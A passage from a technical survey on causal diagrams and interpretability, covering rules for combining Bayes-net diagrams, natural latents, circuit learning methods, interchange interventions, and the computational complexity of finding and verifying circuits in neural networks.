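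Li's proof is built from functional dependences. Its basic gadget is a set of three variables, any two of which are independent and together determine the third. Two independent fair bits and a unit that computes their exclusive-or form such a set. Whenever one of the entailments that Li constructs is false, it has a counterexample made of lists of independent fair bits and exclusive-ors of those bits. So the problem is undecidable even for networks whose inputs are independent fair bits and whose units compute exclusive-ors, provided that a group of units can contain any number of bits. No source seems to state this version, but it follows from the construction.

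The construction depends on exact probabilities. The gadget's variables must be uniform, and the argument about A, B and V shows that the gadget's three independences can't all be structural unless the variables are constant. If a researcher accepts only independences that survive small changes in the distribution of inputs, Li's proof doesn't apply. It seems to be unknown whether a different proof would work for structural independences.

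## Interpretability methods that reason from independence

In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth and David Lorell use causal diagrams to derive new facts about a distribution from known ones, without going back to the data. Usually a diagram and a set of conditional probabilities together define a distribution. Wentworth and Lorell instead take the distribution as given and use diagrams only to state its properties. Each step of a proof takes some diagrams that the distribution satisfies and produces another that it must also satisfy.

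### Rules for combining diagrams

In a chain such as X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, the re-rooting rule lets us choose any variable as the root and point every arrow away from it. Choosing X₃ gives X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ → X₄. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a product on an assembly line, where Xᵢ is its state after step i. The re-rooted chain misdescribes the physical process, since a badly drilled hole at step 3 doesn't change what happened at step 1. But it fits exactly the same distributions as the original chain, because the two diagrams are Markov equivalent.

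According to the joint independence rule, variables are mutually independent if each is independent of all the others taken together. Pairwise independence isn't enough, as the three bits in the exclusive-or example show.

The Frankenstein rule combines two diagrams over the same variables. The diagrams must share an ordering of the variables in which no arrow in either diagram points from a later variable to an earlier one. We can then build a new diagram by choosing, for each variable, which diagram all its incoming arrows come from. Any distribution that satisfies both original diagrams also satisfies the new one.

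For example, the chain W → X → Y → Z and a second diagram with arrows W → X, W → Z, X → Z and Y → Z both respect the ordering W, X, Y, Z. If we take the arrow into Z from the chain and the remaining arrows from the second diagram, we get W → X and Y → Z, with no arrows between the two pairs. We derived the same conclusion by contraction in an earlier section.

The rule works because, once we fix an ordering, a diagram imposes a separate condition on each variable, that it is independent of the earlier variables given its parents. Two diagrams with the same ordering give us two such conditions per variable, and we can use either. Without a shared ordering, the rule would lead to false conclusions. For example, every distribution of X and Y satisfies both X → Y and Y → X. If we took the arrows into X from the first diagram and the arrows into Y from the second, we would have no arrows, and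 would wrongly conclude that any two variables are independent.

Sometimes we need to re-root diagrams before combining them. Suppose one diagram has only the arrow A → C, with B unconnected, and another has only B → C, with A unconnected. In the ordering A, B, C, the Frankenstein rule returns only the two originals. But we can re-root them by reversing the arrows to get C → A in the first and C → B in the second. We can then combine them by treating A as in the second diagram and B as in the first, where each has no incoming arrows. The result has no arrows at all, so A, B and C are mutually independent.

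The stitching rule is for diagrams that only partly overlap. Consider a thermostat with a sensor reading S, an internal state M and a heater setting H, in a room whose temperature is R before the heater acts and R′ afterwards. An engineer who studies the device finds S → M → H. Someone who studies the room, without seeing M, finds R → S → H together with arrows from R and H to R′. If the device and the room interact only through the sensor and the heater, so that M ⟂ (R, R′) | S, H, we can stitch the diagrams together:

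R → S → M → H → R′, with another arrow R → R′.

M takes its incoming arrows from the engineer's diagram, and R and R′ take theirs from the other. If a shared variable has a parent that appears in only one diagram, it takes its incoming arrows from that diagram. H, for example, takes its arrows from the engineer's diagram because its parent M appears only there. The rule requires that no shared variable have one parent found only in the first diagram and another found only in the second. It also requires an ordering of the variables that fits both diagrams, which here is R, S, M, H, R′.

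### Errors in bits

Real data rarely satisfy a diagram exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a distribution is from satisfying it. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution and the product that the diagram prescribes:

Σ p(x₁, …, xₙ) · log₂ [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁ | parents of X₁) · … · p(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)) ].

The error is zero exactly when the distribution satisfies the diagram. If we list the variables in an order that respects the arrows, the error splits into one conditional mutual information per variable, I(Xᵢ; all earlier variables | parents of Xᵢ).

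Each rule has an approximate version. Re-rooting a chain leaves its error unchanged. For the joint independence, Frankenstein and stitching rules, the error of the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of the premises. Suppose the chain W → X → Y → Z above has an error of 0.03 bits, with 0.01 from Y and 0.02 from Z. If the other diagram has an error of 0.05 bits, all from Y, the combined diagram has an error of at most 0.08 bits. Counting only the terms we used, 0.05 for Y and 0.02 for Z, lowers this bound to 0.07 bits.

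Errors that add up in this way are manageable in short proofs. A proof that combines fifty diagrams, each with an error of 0.02 bits, guarantees only that the result is within 1 bit, which is too loose to be useful for a conclusion about a single coin flip.

### Natural latents

The rules were preparation for a question about translating concepts. Two people, or a person and an AI system, may make the same predictions while using different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one party can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, no matter which variable the other uses.

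They consider two observable quantities X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that an agent uses to explain them. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: X₁ ⟂ X₂ | Λ, so Λ accounts for everything the observables have in common.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated regions have the same temperature, which can be determined from either region, and their detailed states are approximately independent given that temperature.

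The main theorem says that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let both X₁ and X₂ determine Λ′. The paper's proof is a picture, but its lemmas are enough to reconstruct an argument in four diagrams:

1. X₁ ← Λ → X₂
2. Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂
3. Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′
4. Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′

Diagram 1 is the mediation condition. A variable is constant once we know something that determines it, so we can attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁, which determines Λ′. Attaching another copy to X₂ gives diagram 3, in which Λ d-separates the two copies. Diagram 4, Λ′ ⟂ Λ′ | Λ, therefore holds, so Λ determines Λ′.

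The same steps give a bound on the error. Attaching a copy of Λ′ to X₁ adds at most H(Λ′ | X₁), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when X₁ is known. So

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell work out an example with a coin whose bias, Λ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. The batches are independent given the bias, so the first term is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Wentworth and Lorell allow this much error for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so 0.058 bits is already a valid bound. The actual uncertainty about the median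 given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the loss from adding errors is small here.

The number of observables matters more. The bound becomes loose if we treat 1,000 rolls of a biased die as 1,000 observables, but stays tight if we group them into two observables of 500 rolls each.

The theorem about translation now has a short proof. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem above, Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. He could also use X₂. So X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent, which means it is redundant and therefore natural.

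For example, suppose that a, b, c and d are independent digits. One group of units in a network encodes c and the sum S = a + b, while another group encodes d and S. S is then a natural latent between the groups. An interpreter who describes what the groups share using the pair (a, b) has a finer latent than S, but S is a function of that pair.

The theorem provides no method for finding the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observables are independent given that shared value. The conditions can also hold trivially. If two complete layers of a language model each determine the prompt, then the prompt is a natural latent of the two layers, but an interpreter learns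 nothing about the computation from it.

### Whether the rules can be completed

In a review posted under *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a reader asked, "Can we derive a full classification of such rules?" The reader later asked more precisely how computationally complex it is to decide whether one diagram follows from others over the same variables. If some set of basic moves could generate every such inference in a bounded number of moves, the problem would probably be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Another commenter, who was developing an abstract version of the rules, guessed that there was no full classification.

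Li's theorem on pairs of diagrams applies directly to this kind of question and confirms the guess. With two or more diagrams as premises, no algorithm can decide every case, so the problem isn't in NP or any other class of decidable problems. As with lists of independences, no set of valid inference rules that a program can check is enough to derive every valid inference.

However, Li's two diagrams don't share an ordering. One contains Yᵢ → Xᵢ → Zᵢ and the other contains Zᵢ → Yᵢ, so Yᵢ would have to come both before and after Zᵢ. The Frankenstein rule therefore can't combine them as they stand. Re-rooting doesn't help even in the simplest version of the construction, where four of the variables form the path U – Y – X – Z in one diagram and Y – Z – U – X in the other. Whichever of the four we put first, some arrows still conflict. We could add arrows to one diagram until an ordering worked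 for both, but a diagram with more arrows implies fewer independences.

Li's proof leaves open whether an algorithm could always decide what follows from two diagrams that share an ordering. This case matters for interpretability because all diagrams that follow the fixed layer order of a feedforward network share an ordering. No source seems to settle the question.

Deciding what two diagrams together entail is easy when every combination of values has positive probability. Each variable then depends only on the parents it has in both diagrams, so the pair is equivalent to a single diagram with just those arrows. But in a deterministic network most combinations never occur, and this rule can fail. For instance, if A, B and C are copies of one random bit, they satisfy both the diagram with A → B → C and the one with A → B and A → C. C has no parent that appears in both diagrams, yet it depends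 on A and B.

A proof system also has to be sound, and one of the published rules wasn't. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* originally stated that one can reorder the variables in a complete subgraph (a group with an arrow between every two members) in any way that doesn't create a cycle. In the chain U → X → Y, the variables X and Y form a complete subgraph, so the rule allows U → X ← Y. But this collider implies U ⟂ Y, which is false when all three variables are copies of one bit.

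A reader helped find the mistake, and Wentworth and Lorell marked the rule as wrong. It is still valid when no arrows enter the group from outside, which is enough for the post's example proof. They later replaced all their single-diagram rules with one general rule: if every distribution that satisfies one diagram also satisfies another, the second diagram's error is no larger than the first's.

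A computer can check whether this rule applies by using d-separation to test the two diagrams for inclusion, and this test would have rejected the step from U → X → Y to U → X ← Y. A computer can also check the Frankenstein rule's ordering condition, since two diagrams share an ordering exactly when their combined arrows form no cycle. Checking proofs of this kind by machine would take little computation, even though no program can find a proof for every valid entailment.

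### Learning circuits from activations

One can also try to learn a diagram from recorded activations instead of deriving it. In interpretability, a circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour of a network. Most methods for finding circuits intervene on a network's components, or use gradients to estimate what an intervention would do. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that avoids this computation by using only activations from ordinary runs.

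CircuitLasso records the activations of the chosen components on many inputs. It then fits each component as a weighted sum of earlier components, with a penalty (the lasso) proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and each remaining weight becomes an arrow in the circuit. The arrows follow the order of the network's layers, so the method doesn't have to infer their direction.

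Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers with known circuits. They compared it with two versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations, and counted how many arrows each method got wrong on average.

| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
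| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 |

About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missing arrows. A nonlinear version reduced the average to 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long.

These results are encouraging, but the two adding networks from earlier sections show how the method can go wrong. The two-step network outputs u + w and the direct network outputs v, but their activations are identical, so CircuitLasso must give the same circuit for both. The output can be written as v, with a single weight of 1, or as u + w, with two weights of 1. The lasso selects the option with the smaller total weight, so it draws an arrow from v to the output. This is correct for the direct network but wrong for the two-step one.

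Yin and colleagues treat the linear model as an approximation of a nonlinear computation, and say they don't rely on theorems that would guarantee recovery of the true causal graph. Such theorems usually assume independent noise, which a language model's activations don't have. The apparent noise in the fitted equations is the error from the linear approximation.

The method's speed matters most for sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations using a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than individual units. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features of GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They traced a feature for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. But they also found an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst to a "-self" feature.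 They consider this arrow spurious and probably due to the two often occurring in the same sentence. Another path led from eating food to hunger, the reverse of the expected order.

A circuit can be useful even if some of its arrows are wrong. In one test, Yin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender went together. They then used CircuitLasso to select features and removed those they recognized as related to gender. With Google's Gemma-2-9B model, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 70.8% to 81.5%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 96.9%. An intervention-based method reached 77.1% before retraining and 96.0% after. Selecting the features took 107 seconds with CircuitLasso and 908 seconds with the intervention-based method, not counting the time people spent interpreting them.

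In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model itself. They assume that a few hidden factors carry all influence between low-level variables. For example, if three units all influence the same four later units, one factor can replace the twelve arrows. They prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the low-level model. To recover the factors uniquely, they also assume that each factor has its own "anchors", which are low-level variables that influence only that factor or respond only to it.

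They tried the method on a network that does arithmetic and could judge the learned abstraction only qualitatively. In a fully connected layer, every unit influences every unit in the next, so a single factor containing the whole layer would satisfy the assumption about shared influence. The learned graph has to leave out weak connections for the abstraction to be more informative than that.

### Causal graphs from attention

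An earlier paper, *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023), applies independence tests to a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. It takes the matrix A of attention weights in the last attention layer for one input and treats A · Aᵀ as the covariance matrix of the tokens. From this it computes partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables are correlated after controlling for others, and passes them to a standard algorithm for learning causal graphs.

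Suppose three tokens have these attention weights:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The covariance of tokens 1 and 3 is 0.25. Token 2 has a variance of 0.5, and its covariances with tokens 1 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.25. Given token 2, the remaining covariance of tokens 1 and 3 is 0.25 − 0.5 · 0.25/0.5 = 0. The algorithm therefore connects token 1 to token 2 and token 2 to token 3, but not token 1 to token 3, even though token 3 gives a quarter of its attention to token 1. By the re-rooting rule, it can't determine which way the arrows in this chain point.

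Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the algorithm allows, under strong assumptions: each input comes from its own causal model, the relations are linear with Gaussian noise, and the distribution is faithful to the graph. The graph describes causal relations among the tokens, such as the films in a user's viewing history, not the computation inside the transformer. They used the algorithm to explain the outputs of sentiment classification and recommendation models.

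Later work has moved away from raw attention. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, point out that by the deeper layers each token's representation already mixes information from many others. A large attention weight on a token therefore doesn't mean the token has a large effect on the output. They train transformers to predict time series and measure how sensitive each prediction is to each past value. In simulations, this recovered the causes of each variable at least as well as standard methods for learning causal graphs.

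Wang and colleagues still assume faithfulness, and they also assume that no variable affects another instantly. Their method, like the attention method, finds the causal graph of the data. But a gradient measures how a small change to the input would change the output, so it contains information about interventions that is missing from recorded activations.

### Entailments with no approximate version

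The diagram rules all have approximate versions in which errors simply add. Some valid entailments don't. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, study when an exact entailment can be turned into an inequality that bounds the conclusion's conditional mutual information by a fixed multiple of the premises' total. The section on undecidability included an entailment for which this is impossible, where the four statements

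C ⟂ D | A, C ⟂ D | B, A ⟂ B and B ⟂ C | D

together entail C ⟂ D.

Kenig and Suciu prove this with an example, adapted from Kaced and Romashchenko, with four possible outcomes for (A, B, C, D). The outcomes (0,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,1) each have probability 1/2 − t, and (1,0,1,0) and (1,1,0,0) each have probability t. The first three premises hold exactly. For example, C ⟂ D | A holds because C is always 0 when A = 0, and D is always 0 when A = 1. Only B ⟂ C | D fails, by a small amount.

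| t | I(B; C \| D), in bits | I(C; D), in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | About 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | About 350 |

When t becomes ten times smaller, the error in the conclusion becomes about ten times smaller, but the error in the premise becomes a hundred times smaller. The ratio of the conclusion's error to the premise's error grows without limit as t shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the premise's error can bound the conclusion's error. The conclusion still approaches independence as the premises do, unlike in the entailments mentioned earlier that fail in the limit.

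This also gives an example of an entailment that Wentworth and Lorell's rules can't prove. Each of the four premises can be written as a diagram that imposes only that premise's independence, with the conditional mutual information as its error. A proof with their rules would use each premise a finite number of times, and errors add at each step, so the proof would bound I(C; D) by a fixed multiple of the sum of the premises' errors. Kenig and Suciu show that no such bound is possible.

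They also prove that a weaker approximate version always exists if the entailment holds in the limit. For any small number δ, there is a multiple λ such that the conclusion's error is at most λ times the premises' total error plus δ times the joint entropy of all the variables. However, λ may have to be very large when δ is small.

For other entailments, the multiple has a known upper limit. If each premise is either a functional dependence or an independence that mentions all n variables, the multiple is at most n²/4, and it is 1 if the conclusion is also a functional dependence. For entailments that follow from Shannon's inequalities, a fixed multiple exists, but the proven upper limit is the factorial of 2ⁿ, which is about 20 trillion for four variables. Such large multiples seem unnecessary in practice, since the largest that Kenig and Suciu show to be necessary is 3.

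### Testing independence from samples

Before researchers can derive anything from independences, they have to establish that the independences hold. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test can do this when the conditioning variable Z is continuous. If a test wrongly rejects X ⟂ Y | Z at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also rejects at most 5% of the time when X and Y are dependent given Z, no matter how large the sample. Such a test detects dependence no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

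Conditional independence is hard to test because a continuous variable can hide information in its far decimal places. Let X and Y be copies of the same fair coin flip, and let Z be an unrelated random number between 0 and 1. X and Y are dependent given Z. If we change Z so that its hundredth decimal digit is even for heads and odd for tails, Z looks just as random as before, but it now determines both X and Y, so they are independent given Z. A test could check the hundredth digit, but it would also have to check the next digit and every more complicated code.

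Ordinary independence doesn't have this problem, because one can shuffle the values of Y and check whether the original relationship with X was stronger than chance. Conditional independence doesn't have it either when Z has only a few values, because one can test whether X and Y are independent at each value of Z. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to activations stored on a computer, because they have finitely many digits. But this helps little in practice when Z is a group of units, because the same combination of values may never occur twice in a sample.

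The theorem doesn't rule out tests that make assumptions about the data. Shah and Peters propose one that predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is reliable if both predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss dependences that leave the errors uncorrelated. Testing for any dependence between the errors, not just correlation, can give false positives. If X and Y are each Z multiplied by separate random noise, they are independent given Z, but their errors tend to be large at the same time because both grow with Z.

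Conditional independence also becomes testable if the distribution of X given Z is known. Interpretability researchers can sometimes know this distribution because they can choose the inputs. The adding network needs no statistical test, because a program can run all 1,000 inputs and compute every conditional mutual information exactly.

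## Checking an abstraction by intervening on the network

Running the adding network on all 1,000 inputs gives the exact distribution of its activations, but it doesn't show which activations the network uses to produce its answer. An interchange intervention shows this because it changes one group of activations and leaves the others alone.

### One interchange, step by step

The hypothesis is that the network computes S = a + b and then O = S + c, with the unit u carrying S. To test it with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6):

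1. Run the network on the source input and record u, which is 9.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the hidden units, where u = 3, v = 6 and w = 3.
3. Replace u with 9, leave v and w as they are, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S is 9 on the source input and c is 3 on the base input, so the output should be 12.

The two-step network outputs u + w = 12, as predicted. The direct network outputs v, which is still 6.

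Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchanges in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The table gives this accuracy over all one million pairs of inputs, where a′, b′ and c′ are the digits of the source input.

| Network | Group for S | Output after the interchange | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | {u} | a′ + b′ + c | 100% |
| Direct | {u} | a + b + c | 6.7% |
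| Direct | {v} | a′ + b′ + c′ | 10% |

The direct network gets 6.7% with {u} because in some pairs the first two digits have the same sum in both inputs, so the swap shouldn't change the output. The score therefore depends on which pairs a researcher chooses. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the base and source are always the same input, the score is the network's ordinary accuracy. The direct network gets 100% in that case. If we use only pairs for which the algorithm's output should change, it gets 0% with {u}.

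The undecidability theorems don't apply to this test, because the network, the algorithm and the alignment are all given. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, one program can answer every question of this kind by running all the interchanges. Language models meet this condition, because their context windows limit the length of a prompt.

### What interventions add to observation

Pearl's causal hierarchy runs from observations through interventions to counterfactuals, and answers at one level generally don't determine those at the next. The two adding networks show this for observations and interventions, because we can distinguish them by setting u but not by observation alone.

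Interventions can fail to determine counterfactuals in the same way. Suppose a hidden fair coin determines whether a patient would recover without a drug. The drug might do nothing, or it might reverse every outcome, curing patients who would have stayed ill and keeping ill those who would have recovered. Either way, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover, so no trial can distinguish the two possibilities. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it if the drug does nothing, and would have stayed ill without it if the drug reverses outcomes.

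A researcher can run a network on the same input with and without the change to u, so an interchange shows a counterfactual, namely what the network would have done on that input if u had been different. A doctor can't make the same comparison, because they can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

The difference between containing a quantity and using it also matters in trained networks. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, counting positions from the right and starting at 0. The answer is the whole part of N/Bᴰ, reduced modulo B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, it is 15. The networks were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of N and B that weren't in the training data.

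The natural way to evaluate the formula is to compute Bᴰ, then N/Bᴰ, and so on. Linear probes found these quantities at the token for D. The probe for N/Bᴰ explained 96% of the variance in that quantity, while a linear prediction from N, B and D explained 50%. Untrained networks already contained much of this information.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D token with what they would have read on another input. If the output positions got N/Bᴰ from the D token, changing N or B in the other input should change the answer.

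| What differs in the other input | Answer stays the same | Answer switches to the other input's |
|---|---|---|
| Only N | 100% | 0% |
| Only B | 100% | 0% |
| Only D | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries D, not the quotient, even though the quotient is readable at the token. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention routes that could do most of the task. The routes they found reached 93.4% accuracy on their own and kept N, B and D mostly separate until the output positions. Another route could still carry an intermediate result, but the search makes the step-by-step account suggested by the probes much less likely.

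### The cost of testing every interchange

With n inputs, there are n² interchanges if we swap one intermediate variable, and nᵏ⁺¹ if we swap k variables at once, each from its own source input. Geiger and colleagues count them for a network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike. With three possible shapes in each of four places, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one of the algorithm's two intermediate variables gives 81² = 6,561 interchanges, and swapping both gives 81³ = 531,441. A computer can run all of these, but GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and so about 10⁹⁴ pairs.

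Researchers therefore have to sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen interchanges all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would fail. We can't infer from this how the network behaves on a different distribution of inputs.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how much that can matter, although the example involves removing inputs rather than swapping internal activations. A classifier recognizes digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks are enough to determine all its predictions. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, it takes 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions. Because the classifier is a decision tree, he could check all possible inputs by comparing its branches instead of running each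 input.

Simas shows that checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Checking an abstraction with a given alignment appears to be equally hard, though no source seems to state this. A failed interchange is short evidence for "no" because it consists of only a few inputs, and the check is coNP-hard because it includes checking whether the network and the algorithm agree on all ordinary runs. In the worst case, checking an abstraction this way is still far easier than deciding what a list of independences implies, even for binary variables.

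### The cost of finding a circuit

A researcher without an alignment or a candidate circuit has to search for one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search for multi-layer perceptrons, plain feedforward networks that also form part of every standard transformer. A circuit here is a set of neurons, and it is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when we remove all the other neurons.

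| Question | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can removing a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can fixing a few neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying a few neurons' activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
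| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't lose | Polynomial time | Open |

Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some choice passes a quick check. Solving a Σ₂ᵖ problem means deciding whether some choice works in every case, of which there may be exponentially many, as when a circuit must match the network on all inputs. Solving a #P problem means counting the solutions of an NP problem.

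Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size. But a program can translate the NP-complete questions into questions about logical formulas, for which good solvers exist. No such translation is known for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete question.

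The last question in the table has a fast algorithm. Adding neurons one at a time, in any order, gives a sequence of circuits from the empty circuit to the full network. The empty circuit doesn't reproduce the output and the full network does, so at some point adding a neuron turns a circuit that fails into one that succeeds. Binary search can find such a neuron among a million with about 20 tests. The circuit ending with that neuron is sufficient and fails without it, but may contain many other neurons that it doesn't need.

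Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods succeed because they solve this easier problem. One such method tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the output barely changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, and the circuits it finds may fail on other inputs. These are worst-case results, and the problem could be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, but they recommend looking for easier questions that still have useful answers.

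### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, instead of sampling. They join the full network and a copy of the proposed circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input in a continuous region around some given examples. The search for a circuit starts from the full network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that what remains still matches the full network.

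They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on networks for four image datasets. A circuit is "robust" if it agrees with the network throughout the region.

| Dataset | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, proof | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
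| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The proofs took thousands of times more computation, but the circuits are only slightly larger. The removed components must also be given some value, and circuits found by setting them to zero or to their average often failed when the components took other values they could actually have. Between 33% and 63% of those circuits were robust to such changes. Hadad and colleagues could also guarantee this robustness, in about three to ninety minutes per circuit. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

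Even a proven circuit may not be the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the exclusive-or of six components, whose values are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Everything except one x₂ cancels, so the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also outputs x₂ and fails if we remove any one component, but we can remove v₂ and v₃ together. {v₂, v₄} can't lose any component or combination of components, yet {v₁} is smaller still. They prove that removing components one at a time reaches a circuit like {v₂, v₄} or {v₁}, from which nothing more can go, provided that adding components never spoils a good circuit. Certain combinations of their guarantees ensure this.

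### Many explanations with perfect scores

Both {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} reproduce the output, but {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common such conflicts are in trained networks. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that it was small enough for them to list every circuit. They then analysed it in two ways.

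A search that started from circuits found 85 that compute exclusive-or perfectly on their own. The next step was to look for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. There can be several, because a neuron's activations can be divided in different places into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. For example, if a neuron's activation is the sum of two bits, it can be 0, 1 or 2. Dividing between 0 and 1 makes the neuron an OR gate, while dividing between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

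They started with two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates, then looked for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

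Some of these differences may be harmless. In the two-step adding network, {u} and {u, v} both score 100% as the group for S, because the output ignores v. Disagreement about the algorithm is more serious, since two algorithms with different intermediate steps can't both be the single correct description. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Where uniqueness does matter, preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough, because this still left more than one in their experiments. They consider stricter tests more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

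### The non-linear representation dilemma

The number of explanations also depends on which alignment maps we allow. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions given earlier, if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice.

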